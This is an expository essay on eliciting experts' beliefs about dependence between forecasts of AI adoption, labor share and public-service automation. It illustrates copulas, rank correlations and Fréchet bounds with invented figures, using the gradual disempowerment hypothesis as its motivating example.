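# Eliciting dependence between AI's societal indicators from experts

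## Societal indicators, single forecasts and joint forecasts

Dependence elicitation means asking experts how uncertain quantities are related, so that analysts can estimate the probability of particular combinations of values. It is part of the wider field of expert judgement, in which analysts question experts in a structured way because data are missing or too expensive to collect, or because the events have not happened yet. Risk analysts have used dependence elicitation for accidents in nuclear plants and for insurance losses that occur together.

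Surveys about artificial intelligence often ask experts to forecast societal indicators. An indicator is a measured quantity with a stated definition, place and date, such as the share of US firms using AI at the end of 2030. Surveys usually ask about each indicator separately, which gives one forecast per indicator but doesn't show whether an expert expects the changes to happen together. That information matters a good deal for hypotheses about several indicators moving together, such as gradual disempowerment, but many other uses hardly need it. A statistical office planning its next survey of firms, for example, needs little more than a forecast of adoption.

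### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces their participation, without any single takeover event. They hold that these systems serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but mostly because the systems need people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers and so direct what firms produce. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. Ideas need people to pass them on, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

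If AI systems can do the work, generate the tax revenue and spread the ideas, people are needed less and there is less pressure to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an existing example. These states live on oil money or similar income, so they depend less on taxing their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

In the milder version of the scenario, called relative disempowerment, output grows quickly, so an observer who tracked only GDP would see a success. People may live well on capital income or state transfers, but the share of income earned from work drifts toward zero, and people's influence over economic decisions shrinks with it.

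Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three domains may not check one another, because harmful influence passes between them as readily as helpful influence. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both policy and public attitudes. A state could tax and redistribute the income that workers lose, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shifts the burden onto the state, and that citizens who live on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes have lost one way to influence it. They also argue that the same incentives to replace people operate independently in every domain.

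Unlike the other two arguments, the last one depends on a change in one domain helping to cause a change in another, as would happen if economic losses weakened people's influence over the state. If cheaper and better AI drives both changes, they will also tend to arrive together, though neither causes the other. An expert's joint forecast could look the same in either case. The hypothesis would therefore lead one to expect a forecast that the indicators will move together, but such a forecast is weak support for the specific claim of mutual reinforcement.

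There is also disagreement about whether the domains reinforce each other at all. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in the scenario runs only toward greater risk, and that the scenario leaves out organized opposition, conflict and people's tendency to resist pressure. On this view, a sharp fall in workers' income might provoke voters into blocking the automation of government offices. This objection is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider the idea of checks and balances before rejecting it. But they reject it by argument and historical example, and Jedlička relies on social theory and on analogies that the paper describes as mainly heuristic. Neither side estimates how strong the links are. Two experts could therefore agree on the forecast for every indicator and still disagree about whether a bad outcome on one makes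 a bad outcome on another more likely.

### Three indicators

Three indicators are enough to illustrate the problem. AI adoption is the share of firms that use AI. It matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms into handing decisions as well as routine tasks to AI, with more cautious firms falling behind. Labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. It measures how much production still depends on people and how much they earn to spend. Public-service automation is the share of government work that software does without an official. It matters because officials, judges and police officers apply rules with discretion and can refuse an order.

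These three indicators are imperfect stand-ins. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot may count as an adopter just as much as a firm that lets AI choose its suppliers, and none of the indicators measures culture. Choosing exact definitions and data series is a separate problem. Still, labor share is among the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose for detecting disempowerment, and they say it is crucial to track how changes in one domain affect the others.

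Most current monitoring looks at one series at a time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) grades twelve US series for signs of "transformation", which the lab defines as explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it found strong evidence in two series, mild evidence in three and none in seven. One of the two is the capital share, the part of income that goes to owners of capital. The rest is the labor share, so in a full transformation the capital share would approach 100%. Growth in total factor productivity, the output gain that extra labor and capital do not explain, showed no break from recent levels.

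The capital share's grade needs some care. The lab describes the rise as a long-running trend, which means that it began well before today's AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues, however, describe the US labor share as remarkably stable at about 60% for over a century. These descriptions are in tension, probably because they draw on different series and periods. More important here, each of the twelve grades covers only one series, so readers have to decide for themselves what a rising capital share combined with flat productivity growth implies.

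### Marginal distributions, joint distributions and dependence

Suppose a survey asks an economist what share of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2030, and she gives 25%, 40% and 65% as her 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. She therefore sees a 5% chance that the share will be below 25%, a 5% chance that it will be above 65%, and even odds that it will fall on either side of 40%, her median. A smooth curve through such points gives her marginal distribution, meaning her probabilities for one indicator taken alone. This distribution is a function F, where F(x) is the probability that the indicator turns out no higher than x, so F(40) = 0.5.

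For labor share she might give 52%, 57% and 61%, and these numbers define a second marginal distribution, G, with G(57) = 0.5. (All of these figures are invented.)

Her joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values, such as adoption above 40% together with a labor share below 57%. It can be written as a function H(x, y), the probability that adoption is at most x and labor share is at most y. Anyone who has the joint distribution can recover each marginal by adding up the probabilities over all values of the other indicator. The marginals alone are generally not enough to recover the joint distribution, because different joint distributions can have the same marginals.

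Dependence fills the gap. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review, defines two quantities as independent for a person if information about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. Dependence is the absence of independence, and the review describes it as "a property of an expert's belief about the quantities". Two experts with different knowledge can therefore hold different views of the dependence without either reasoning incorrectly. It also follows that dependence has no direction. If learning the adoption figure would change the economist's view of labor share, then learning the labor share would change her view of adoption, whichever she believes to be the cause.

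Asking experts about each quantity separately remains popular even when the goal is a joint distribution. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of methods for turning expert knowledge into the starting distributions of Bayesian statistics, calls the underlying assumption "subjective independence", meaning that learning more about one quantity would not change the expert's opinion about the others. Few economists would accept this assumption for AI adoption and labor share.

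### Rank correlation

People commonly summarize a relationship between two quantities in a single number. The following five countries are invented, as are their figures.

| Country | AI adoption (% of firms) | Labor share (% of income) | Public-service automation (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 62 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 63 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 57 | 12 |
| D | 45 | 58 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 15 |

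Adoption rises down the table, and labor share mostly falls. A rank correlation measures how consistent such a pattern is, on a scale from −1 to 1, using only the order of the values. It has two common versions.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. From lowest to highest, the countries rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on adoption and 4, 5, 2, 3, 1 on labor share. The gaps between each country's two ranks are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 4, and their squares sum to 36. With n countries and no ties, rho equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) / (n(n² − 1)), so here it is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8.

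Kendall's tau compares pairs of countries. A pair is concordant if the country with higher adoption also has the higher labor share, and discordant if it has the lower. Five countries form ten pairs, of which only A with B and C with D are concordant. The concordance probability, the chance that a randomly drawn pair is concordant, is 0.2. Tau is the concordant share minus the discordant share, or 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The same calculations for adoption and public-service automation give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.6. Because rho and tau can differ for the same data, an analyst who receives "0.6" from an expert has to know which one the expert meant.

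The better-known Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and measures how close the points lie to a straight line. *Probabilistic modelling of atmosphere-surface coupling with a copula Bayesian network* (2025) notes that it is limited to linear relationships and that re-expressing a variable on another scale can change it. In the invented table, the Pearson correlation between adoption and labor share is −0.93. Replacing adoption by its logarithm changes it to −0.86 but leaves rho and tau unchanged, because the countries stay in the same order.

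A rank correlation of 1 means that one quantity always rises when the other does, and −1 means that it always falls when the other rises. Independent quantities have a rank correlation of 0, but dependent quantities can have one too. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, for example, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete. An expert who believed in that path would consider automation and wages closely related, yet the rise and fall could cancel out and leave a rank correlation near 0. As *On the quantification and efficient propagation of imprecise probabilities with copula dependence* (2018) points out, a correlation coefficient of any kind fully determines the dependence only in special cases.

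Each row of the table is a country, whereas the economist is forecasting one country at one date. Her joint distribution is like a very long table in which each row is a possible American economy at the end of 2030. A rank correlation summarizes how consistently higher adoption goes with a higher or lower labor share across those rows. It may well differ from the correlation across countries, because rich countries might combine high adoption with a high labor share for reasons that have little to do with what further adoption would do in any one of them.

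### One pair of marginals, three relationships

A scatter plot of a hundred equally likely futures can show the economist's joint forecast, with adoption on the horizontal axis and labor share on the vertical axis. The dots' horizontal positions give her marginal distribution for adoption, and their vertical positions give her marginal distribution for labor share. If any two dots swap their labor-share values, both marginals stay the same because each axis still has the same hundred values, but the swap changes which values of adoption and labor share occur together. Repeated swaps can produce very different joint distributions.

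The cloud could be a band that slopes downward, so that, say, forty of the fifty futures with adoption above 40% have a labor share below 57%. An economist who expects AI mainly to replace workers would forecast this negative relationship, and on learning that adoption was high, she would put the probability of a low labor share at 80%. If the cloud instead spreads evenly with no slope, twenty-five of the fifty high-adoption futures have a low labor share, and learning that adoption was high leaves her probability at 50%. If the cloud slopes upward, only ten of the fifty might have a low labor share. She might expect this if she thought that AI makes workers more productive and raises their pay, or that firms adopt it fastest where labor is scarce and expensive.

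All three economists would give identical answers to a survey that asked about the two indicators separately. But one of them assigns a probability of 40% to high adoption with a low labor share, the combination that most worries proponents of the hypothesis, while another assigns it 25% and the third 10%.

A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 makes this separation exact. Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2018), in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, give it for any number of variables; for two it reads

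H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

Any joint distribution can be written as a combination of its marginal distributions and a function C, called the copula, that joins them. The copula takes two numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the fraction of an indicator's distribution that lies at or below its value, and returns a joint probability. For x = 40 and y = 57 the economist's marginals both give 0.5, so H(40, 57) = C(0.5, 0.5), the probability that adoption and labor share both fall in their lower halves. This probability is 0.10 in the downward-sloping cloud, because only ten of the fifty futures with a low labor share also have low adoption. It is 0.25 in the even cloud and 0.40 in the upward-sloping one. The three clouds have the same marginals and differ only in C. Under independence C multiplies its inputs, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as in the even cloud.

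The theorem also holds in the other direction, so any copula combined with any marginal distributions yields a valid joint distribution. An analyst can therefore keep the single-indicator forecasts that a survey has already collected, ask experts further questions about dependence, and combine the two. Each joint distribution has exactly one copula when the marginals are continuous, but several copulas may fit equally well when an indicator takes only a few values, such as yes or no.

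The copula describes all of the dependence, so it alone determines Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, and revising a marginal forecast does not change them. A rank correlation does not determine the copula, however, because copulas from different families can have the same rank correlation but differ in how often extreme values occur together.

### Where the method came from

Dependence elicitation grew out of nuclear risk analysis and Bayesian statistics. Reactors rely on backup systems, which help little if whatever disables one tends to disable the others. The early reactor study WASH-1400 relied on expert opinion before anyone had observed an accident at a nuclear plant, and many viewed the practice with suspicion. According to *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 revived interest in the study, partly because it had counted human error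 as a source of risk. In 1983 Swain and Guttmann introduced a verbal scale for the dependence between operator errors, and joint European and American nuclear studies later asked experts for conditional probabilities. Bayesian statisticians took up the subject because their models need a prior distribution over several unknowns at once. Werner and colleagues count work by Kadane and colleagues in 1980 and by Gokhale and Press in 1982 among the first studies, followed in the 1990s by Keeney and von Winterfeldt and by Cooke and Kraan. As recently as 2026, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* described the elicitation of dependence as underdeveloped and called for protocols suited to experts unfamiliar with copulas.

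## What separate forecasts leave out of a joint scenario

A joint scenario is a claim about several indicators at once, for example that by the end of 2030 most firms use AI, workers receive a smaller share of income and software does much of the government's work. Separate forecasts supply the marginal distributions for such a scenario but not the copula. The effect of this omission can be calculated, and it varies a great deal with the question the forecasts are used to answer.

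### Three indicators, each with a 10% threshold

The arithmetic is easier if all three indicators rise as human participation falls. AI adoption and public-service automation already do, but labor share falls. The calculations below therefore replace labor share with the share of income that does not go to workers, so a labor share of 57% becomes 43%. This flips the sign of any correlation with labor share and changes nothing else. In the table of five invented countries, the rank correlation of −0.8 between adoption and labor share becomes 0.8.

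Suppose the economist gives a 10% chance that adoption will exceed 60%, a 10% chance that the non-labor share of income will exceed 47%, and a 10% chance that software will do more than 30% of government work without an official. (These figures are invented too.) If she considers the three indicators independent, the chance that all three pass their thresholds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

If she expects the three indicators to move together, the chance that all three pass their thresholds is higher. A normal (or Gaussian) copula models this with the dependence of the multivariate normal distribution, the several-variable version of the bell curve. Each indicator gets a score that follows a standard normal distribution, and it passes its threshold when the score exceeds 1.28, which happens 10% of the time. The scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 if each is √0.5 times a term that all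 three share plus √0.5 times a term of its own. When the shared term is at its average of 0, each indicator has a 3.5% chance of passing, and the chance that all three pass is about 0.004%. When the shared term is 2, which is unusually high, each has a 57% chance, and the chance that all three pass is 19%. Averaging over every value of the shared term, weighted by its probability, gives a 1.56% chance that all three pass.

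A moderate correlation makes the joint scenario about sixteen times as likely as independence does, because one indicator passing raises the probability that the others pass. Adoption passes with probability 10%. Given that it has, the non-labor share passes with probability 32%, and given that both have, public-service automation passes with probability 48%. The product is again about 1.6%. With perfect dependence, where all three always pass or fail together, the joint probability is 10%.

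The 1.6% depends on both the correlation and the choice of a normal copula. A correlation of 0.5 in this copula corresponds to a Kendall's tau of one third, and another copula with the same tau could give a different figure. The word "correlation" also leaves room for error, because common formulas define correlation between events differently. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) took two events with probabilities of 29% and 22% and a correlation of 0.2. One formula gave a 10.1% chance of both events, and another gave about 7%.

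At the medians no numerical averaging is necessary. For three quantities joined by a normal copula, the probability that all of them end up above their medians is

1/8 + (arcsin r₁₂ + arcsin r₁₃ + arcsin r₂₃) / (4π),

where r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ are the correlations of the three pairs. *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits this classical formula to work by David in 1953. The 1/8 is the answer under independence, and each pair adds or subtracts something according to its correlation. If all three correlations equal r, the formula becomes 1/8 + 3 arcsin(r)/(4π). It gives 12.5% for r = 0, 25% for r = 0.5 and 50% for r = 1. The software routine that *Calculations involving the multivariate normal and multivariate t distributions* (2017) describes returns 0.2500246 for the middle case, which agrees with the formula to within the routine's stated error.

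| Question about the three indicators | Independence | Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | Range consistent with the marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all pass their 10% thresholds | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0% to 10% |
| Chance that at least one passes its 10% threshold | 27.1% | 21.8% | 10% to 30% |
| Chance that all end above their medians | 12.5% | 25% | 0% to 50% |
| Expected number that pass their 10% thresholds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

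Dependence moves the first two rows in opposite directions. When the indicators tend to pass together, the passes fall in fewer futures, so more futures have none.

### Fréchet bounds

The last column of the table comes from the Fréchet bounds, which are the lowest and highest joint probabilities that any dependence could produce from the given marginals. They follow from two simple observations. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the three indicators pass. All three can pass only if adoption does, so the joint probability cannot exceed a, and by the same reasoning it cannot exceed b or c. For the lower bound, consider the chance that at least one indicator fails to pass. This chance cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of failing, (1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c), a rule known as Boole's inequality, which is also the basis of the general proof in *Stein's Method for Multivariate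 Extremes* (2013). Subtracting that sum from 1 leaves a + b + c − 2, and since no probability is negative,

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ P(all three pass) ≤ min(a, b, c).

The probability that all n indicators pass their thresholds is at most the smallest of their separate probabilities and at least the sum of those probabilities minus n − 1, or zero if that is negative. According to Ferson and colleagues, George Boole gave the two-event version in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten the bounds without information about dependence. For example, if three indicators each have a 10% chance of passing their thresholds, each passes in ten of a hundred equally likely futures. These may be the same ten futures for all three, which gives a joint probability of 10%, or three groups of ten that do not overlap, which gives zero.

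In relative terms, the bounds are much further apart when each event is unlikely than when each is likely. If the economist gave each indicator a 90% chance of passing, the joint probability would lie between 70% and 90%. That range is 20 percentage points wide, twice the width for three 10% events, but its upper end is less than a quarter above the 72.9% that independence gives. With three 10% events, the joint probability could be anything from zero to 10%, and independence gives 0.1%. Joint scenarios about disempowerment also have bounds that are far apart in relative terms, because they combine outcomes that most forecasters consider individually unlikely. Ferson and colleagues work through three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that at least one occurs lies between 0.003 and 0.006, a factor of two. The chance that all occur lies between 0 and 0.001, while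 independence would put it at six in a billion.

Two indicators can be perfectly opposed, with one always rising as the other falls, but three cannot all be opposed to one another. If adoption moves exactly against the non-labor share and the non-labor share moves exactly against automation, then adoption and automation move together. *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) states that such a relation cannot be defined among more than two variables. The lower bound on the joint probability is still correct with more than two indicators. For any one set of thresholds, some joint distribution reaches it, though no single distribution reaches it for every set. For example, three equal correlations cannot go below −0.5, and at −0.5 the median formula gives a joint probability of exactly zero, which is the lower bound at the medians.

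Ferson and colleagues give bounds on the chance that two events both occur when an analyst knows only the direction of the link between them. If the economist is sure that adoption and the non-labor share do not work against each other, the chance that both pass their 10% thresholds lies between 1% and 10%. If she is sure that they do not reinforce each other, it lies between 0% and 1%. A survey could therefore narrow the range considerably by asking only whether the link is positive or negative.

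The probabilities for each pair of indicators do not determine the probability for all three. With the normal copula and a correlation of 0.5, any two indicators both pass their 10% thresholds with probability 3.2%. If the economist gave only those three pair probabilities, the chance that all three pass could be anything from 0% to 3.2%. At the medians, the two-variable version of the arcsine formula, which *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) lists beside the three-variable one, gives each pair a probability of one third, so the probability for all three could be anywhere from one sixth to one third. The normal copula gives 25%, the midpoint of that range, but this relies on an assumption about how the pairs combine that the pair probabilities do not imply. *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (Lux and Papapantoleon,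 2016) derives bounds of this kind for any number of variables. It applies them to the prices of options on several assets, where market prices supply the marginals, and finds that adding partial information about dependence significantly narrows the range of possible prices.

### Probability bound analysis when the dependence is unknown

Risk analysts often have to calculate with inputs whose relationships nobody has studied. Rowan Iskandar's *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (June 2026) builds the Fréchet approach into a general method for such cases. When the evidence does not justify one exact curve for an input's marginal distribution, the method uses a pair of upper and lower curves, called a probability box. The analyst then cuts each input's probability into slices, and every combination of slices forms a cell. Assumptions about dependence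 affect only how much probability each cell receives.

With three indicators divided into ten slices each, the method would produce a thousand cells. The probabilities of all cells in any one slice of adoption must add up to 10%, and the same holds for the other two indicators. If the indicators are independent, each cell has a probability of 0.1%. If their dependence is unknown, linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the lowest and highest probabilities of an outcome that these totals allow. For the cell where all three indicators are in their top slice, these would be 0% and 10%, the Fréchet bounds.

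Iskandar's worked example is a decision about how many animals in an imported herd to test for disease. The uncertain inputs are the infection probability, the cost of an outbreak, and the test's sensitivity and specificity, the rates at which it correctly identifies diseased and healthy animals. He compares eleven sets of assumptions about how these inputs are related. If all the inputs are independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is at most 0.477. This upper bound rises to 0.502 if the relation between infection probability and outbreak cost is unknown, and to 0.525 if instead the relation between those two inputs and the test's accuracy is unknown. The lower bound is zero in every case.

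These changes are modest, probably because the marginal information was so loose. When an analyst knows little more than an input's lowest, middle and highest values, the range of possible results is already wide before dependence enters. Ferson and colleagues note that, in the more extreme case where an analyst knows only an interval for one of two inputs, dependence usually stops mattering. The smallest differences in Iskandar's table are not meaningful. For example, leaving the relation between sensitivity and specificity open lowers the upper bound from 0.477 to 0.475. Allowing more possibilities cannot lower the true bound, so the drop must come from approximation error. When an expert provides complete marginal distributions for her indicators, as the economist does, more of the remaining uncertainty lies in the dependence.

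Iskandar concludes that analysts should justify assuming independence rather than do so by default. He recommends a copula when they can justify a particular form of dependence and Fréchet bounds when they cannot. Experts often have partial knowledge that falls between these cases, such as the direction of a link, a plausible range for a correlation, or a constraint that rules out some combinations. He says there is still no practical guidance for matching such knowledge to a model. He adds that elicitation methods in health economics often focus on marginal distributions, and he calls for protocols that also ask about rank correlations, extreme values that occur together, and which combinations are feasible.

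### Two mistaken ways to read a list of forecasts

People who see a table of separate forecasts often turn it into a joint scenario without noticing that they have added an assumption.

The economist's medians are 40% for adoption and 43% for the non-labor share. Suppose that her median for public-service automation is 15%. A reader may take these three numbers as a "median scenario", with half of her possible futures worse for human participation and half better. That is true only under perfect dependence. Under independence, all three indicators end above their medians in 12.5% of futures and below them in another 12.5%. In the remaining 75%, some are above and some below, and whether such a future is better or worse than the median scenario depends on how the reader weighs the indicators. A correlation of 0.5 reduces these mixed futures to 50%.

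The list of medians may even describe a future that the expert considers impossible. Suppose she thinks only three futures are possible, all equally likely. In the first, adoption is low, the non-labor share is medium and automation is high. In the second, adoption is medium, the non-labor share is high and automation is low. In the third, adoption is high, the non-labor share is low and automation is medium. The median of every indicator is medium, but all three indicators are never medium in the same future.

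The other mistake is to multiply the separate probabilities. Multiplication is correct when the second probability is conditional on the first event and the third is conditional on the first two, as in the chain of 10%, 32% and 48% above. Separate forecasts provide only the unconditional 10% for each event, and multiplying those assumes independence. The possible error grows quickly as events become rarer. For three 10% events, the joint probability is a hundred times higher under perfect dependence than under independence. For three 1% events it is ten thousand times higher, which can determine whether a planner examines a scenario or dismisses it.

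Professional analysts also assume independence. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (Benoumechiara, Michel and colleagues, 2018) reports that in studies of the reliability of industrial components, data usually exist for each input but not for several inputs together. Most robustness studies therefore sample the inputs as if they were independent, which may badly misjudge the risk. The paper proposes searching for the dependence that produces the worst result. In its tests, this was often perfect dependence between some pair of inputs, as expected when the output only rises or only falls with each input, but sometimes it was a less obvious pattern. Perfect positive dependence is always the worst case for the question of whether all three indicators pass, but it need not be for other outcomes, such as a budget that gains from one indicator and loses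 from another.

### Where separate forecasts are enough

Many useful quantities can be calculated without knowing how the indicators are related, so the case for asking about dependence is weaker than these examples may suggest. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whatever the relationship between its parts, which is why the expected number of indicators past their thresholds is 0.3 in every column of the table. A finance ministry might estimate that it loses 3 billion in payroll taxes for each point that labor share falls and saves 1 billion for each point of government work automated. If the economist expects labor share to fall by two points and automation to rise by eight, the ministry can calculate an expected net gain of 2 billion without a joint forecast.

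The ministry would need a joint forecast to estimate the chance of a shortfall. Positive dependence between automation savings and tax losses would help it, because the savings would tend to come when tax revenue fell. A link that makes the disempowerment scenario more likely can therefore make a budget shortfall less likely, so "risk" is unclear unless the bad outcome is specified.

Unlike the expected value of a sum, the expected value of a product depends on how its factors vary together. The total wage bill, for example, is national income multiplied by the labor share. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with an income of 100 and a labor share of 60%, the other with an income of 200 and a labor share of 40%. The wage bill is 60 in the first and 80 in the second, so its expected value is 70. Multiplying the average income of 150 by the average labor share of 50% gives 75, which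 is too high because income is larger in the future where the labor share is smaller. Kulveit and colleagues describe this combination in their account of relative disempowerment.

Separate forecasts are also sufficient when the Fréchet bounds, the limits that those forecasts place on the joint probability, already answer the question. Suppose an agency would act only if the chance of all three thresholds being passed exceeded 15%. If the forecast for each threshold is 10%, the joint probability cannot exceed 10% whatever the dependence, so the agency does not need to elicit it.

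Dependence can also lower the joint risk, in which case multiplying the separate probabilities overstates it. For example, a fall in workers' income might lead voters to block the automation of government offices, the kind of resistance that Jedlička considers missing from the scenario. With a normal copula and a correlation of −0.5 between the non-labor share and public-service automation, the chance that both pass their 10% thresholds is about 0.07%, against 1% under independence. If high adoption provoked the same resistance, so that it also had a correlation of −0.5 with public-service automation, and adoption and the non-labor share were uncorrelated, the chance that all three ended above their medians would be 4.2% instead of 12.5%.

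Positive and negative correlations can also cancel out. If the correlation is 0.5 between adoption and the non-labor share, −0.5 between the non-labor share and automation, and zero between adoption and automation, the median formula returns 12.5%, the same as under independence, although two of the three pairs are related. A joint probability that matches the product of the separate ones therefore does not show that the indicators are unconnected.

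Redistribution is the most important example for the economic side of the argument. State transfers are not wages, so they don't change the labor share, but they may prevent a fall in households' ability to buy things. Kulveit and colleagues write that a declining labor share would reduce this ability "without unprecedented changes in redistribution". If rapid adoption prompted governments to make such changes, a low labor share and low household purchasing power would coincide less often, and assuming independence would overstate the chance of both.

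### Which questions about disempowerment are joint

The first four of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims concern how societal systems come to serve people, and why they might stop doing so as they rely on people less. Forecasts of single indicators are relevant to much of this. For example, a forecast of labor share is a forecast of how much production still relies on human work, and it can be interpreted without information about the state or culture.

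The last two claims are about how the systems relate to each other. One is that the systems are interdependent, so trouble in one can aggravate trouble in the others. An expert who accepts this should change her probability of heavy public-service automation if she learns that the labor share has collapsed, though a shared cause could also be a reason to change it. The other is that people would likely end up disempowered if the systems became increasingly misaligned with them, "especially in a correlated way". This dispute is about the probability that several bad outcomes occur together. If three outcomes are each forecast at 10%, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

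The difference between the milder and more severe versions of the scenario also depends on how indicators move together. In relative disempowerment people remain well off, while in what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Both versions have a very low labor share but differ in people's purchasing power. Separate forecasts of wages and transfers do not show whether the transfers arrive in the same futures in which wages disappear.

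## Deciding which indicators and links to ask about

Experts can say whether two indicators will move together only if they know exactly what each indicator measures. Before asking for numbers about dependence, an analyst has to define each indicator clearly enough that people can later agree on its value. The analyst then has to work out which indicators could be linked and why, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of indicators.

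### Defining the indicators

Published estimates of the share of firms that use AI range from about a quarter to more than two thirds, and much of the gap comes from differences in definitions.

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is convenient for forecasters because it repeats its question every two weeks. According to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each business answers every twelve weeks. The survey used to ask whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, so a business that used AI only to answer customers' emails might reasonably have said no. Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group reports that adoption by this measure rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

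In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI use in "any of its business functions" (quoted in Federal Reserve, 2026). *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) adds that a supplement to the survey now asks about fifteen functions, including marketing and human resources. Under the new wording, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in the survey covering November 3 to 16, 2025, to 24.6% in the one covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, according to the consultancy Kent Applied's reading of the Census data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison marks the old and new series as not comparable. Joining them would show a jump in adoption in late 2025 that came largely from the change in wording.

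The measured rate of AI use also depends on the unit. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Other sources use different measures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms were using AI.

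These differences would change the meaning of the economist's forecast. She gave 25%, 40% and 65% as her 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles for the end of 2030. If she meant the Census measure, she is almost certain that adoption will rise from its present level, but if she meant the spending measure, her median implies a fall. To avoid this confusion, the question might ask for "the unweighted share of US employer businesses that report using AI in any business function, in the last Census survey period ending in 2030". It should also state what happens if the Bureau rewords its survey question again, for example that the last comparable value will count.

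Labor share has two obvious official measures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes employees' compensation as a percentage of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy but leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a labor share for the nonfarm business sector, which includes an estimate for the self-employed but leaves out government. Both are below the round figure of 60% that economists often use, so the economist's median of 57% might mean a decline from 60% or a recovery from an official figure. The question should name the series and give its latest value. It should also specify which release counts, because the agencies revise their figures. The whole-economy series suits this purpose better because it includes government workers.

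It is harder to find an indicator for public-service automation, because none of the familiar official series measures the share of government work that software does without an official. The United Nations' e-government surveys score how far services are available online, but an official may still read every form submitted online. US federal agencies publish inventories that list their AI systems but not how many decisions those systems make. Public payrolls are well measured, but they also shrink when a government freezes hiring or contracts work out.

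A workable definition would probably have to start with one programme. An analyst could ask what share of first decisions on unemployment benefit claims in 2030 will take effect before any official has examined the case, and settle the answer by auditing a random sample of case records. Decisions by a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends would count towards this share, although auditors would still have to decide how long a look counts as an examination. This definition covers only a small part of the state and leaves out police and courts, where an official's ability to refuse an order may matter most. A longer list of programmes with fixed weights would cover more but require more auditing. Experts would also have no past values to start from, so their marginal distributions would probably be wide.

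### Four meanings of "move together"

Even with exact definitions, an expert who says that adoption and labor share "move together" could mean several things. The table shows five years of data for an invented country.

| Year | AI adoption (%) | Change in adoption | Labor share (%) | Change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | 60.0 | |
| 2 | 14 | +4 | 58.4 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 26 | +12 | 58.2 | −0.2 |
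| 4 | 31 | +5 | 56.7 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 45 | +14 | 56.6 | −0.1 |

Adoption rises every year and labor share falls every year, so the rank correlation between their levels is −1. But the more adoption rises in a year, the less labor share falls, so the rank correlation between their yearly changes is +1. This could happen if a slow trend pushed labor share down while booms led firms both to buy software and to compete for workers.

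Comparing countries can give yet another answer. Suppose in year 5 one neighbouring country has 30% adoption and a 54% labor share, and another has 15% adoption and a 51% labor share. Across the three countries, higher adoption goes with a higher labor share, even though labor share fell in the first country as adoption rose.

The dependence in the economist's joint forecast for the end of 2030 differs from all of these because it concerns departures from her medians, which already include any trend she is sure of. If adoption turned out higher than she expected, would she expect labor share to be above or below her original median? Her answer may depend on the date. For next year, she may be most unsure whether the economy will boom, which could push both indicators up. For ten years ahead, she may be most unsure how capable AI will become, and more capable AI could push adoption up and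 labor share down. She could then reasonably give a positive correlation for next year and a negative one for ten years ahead.

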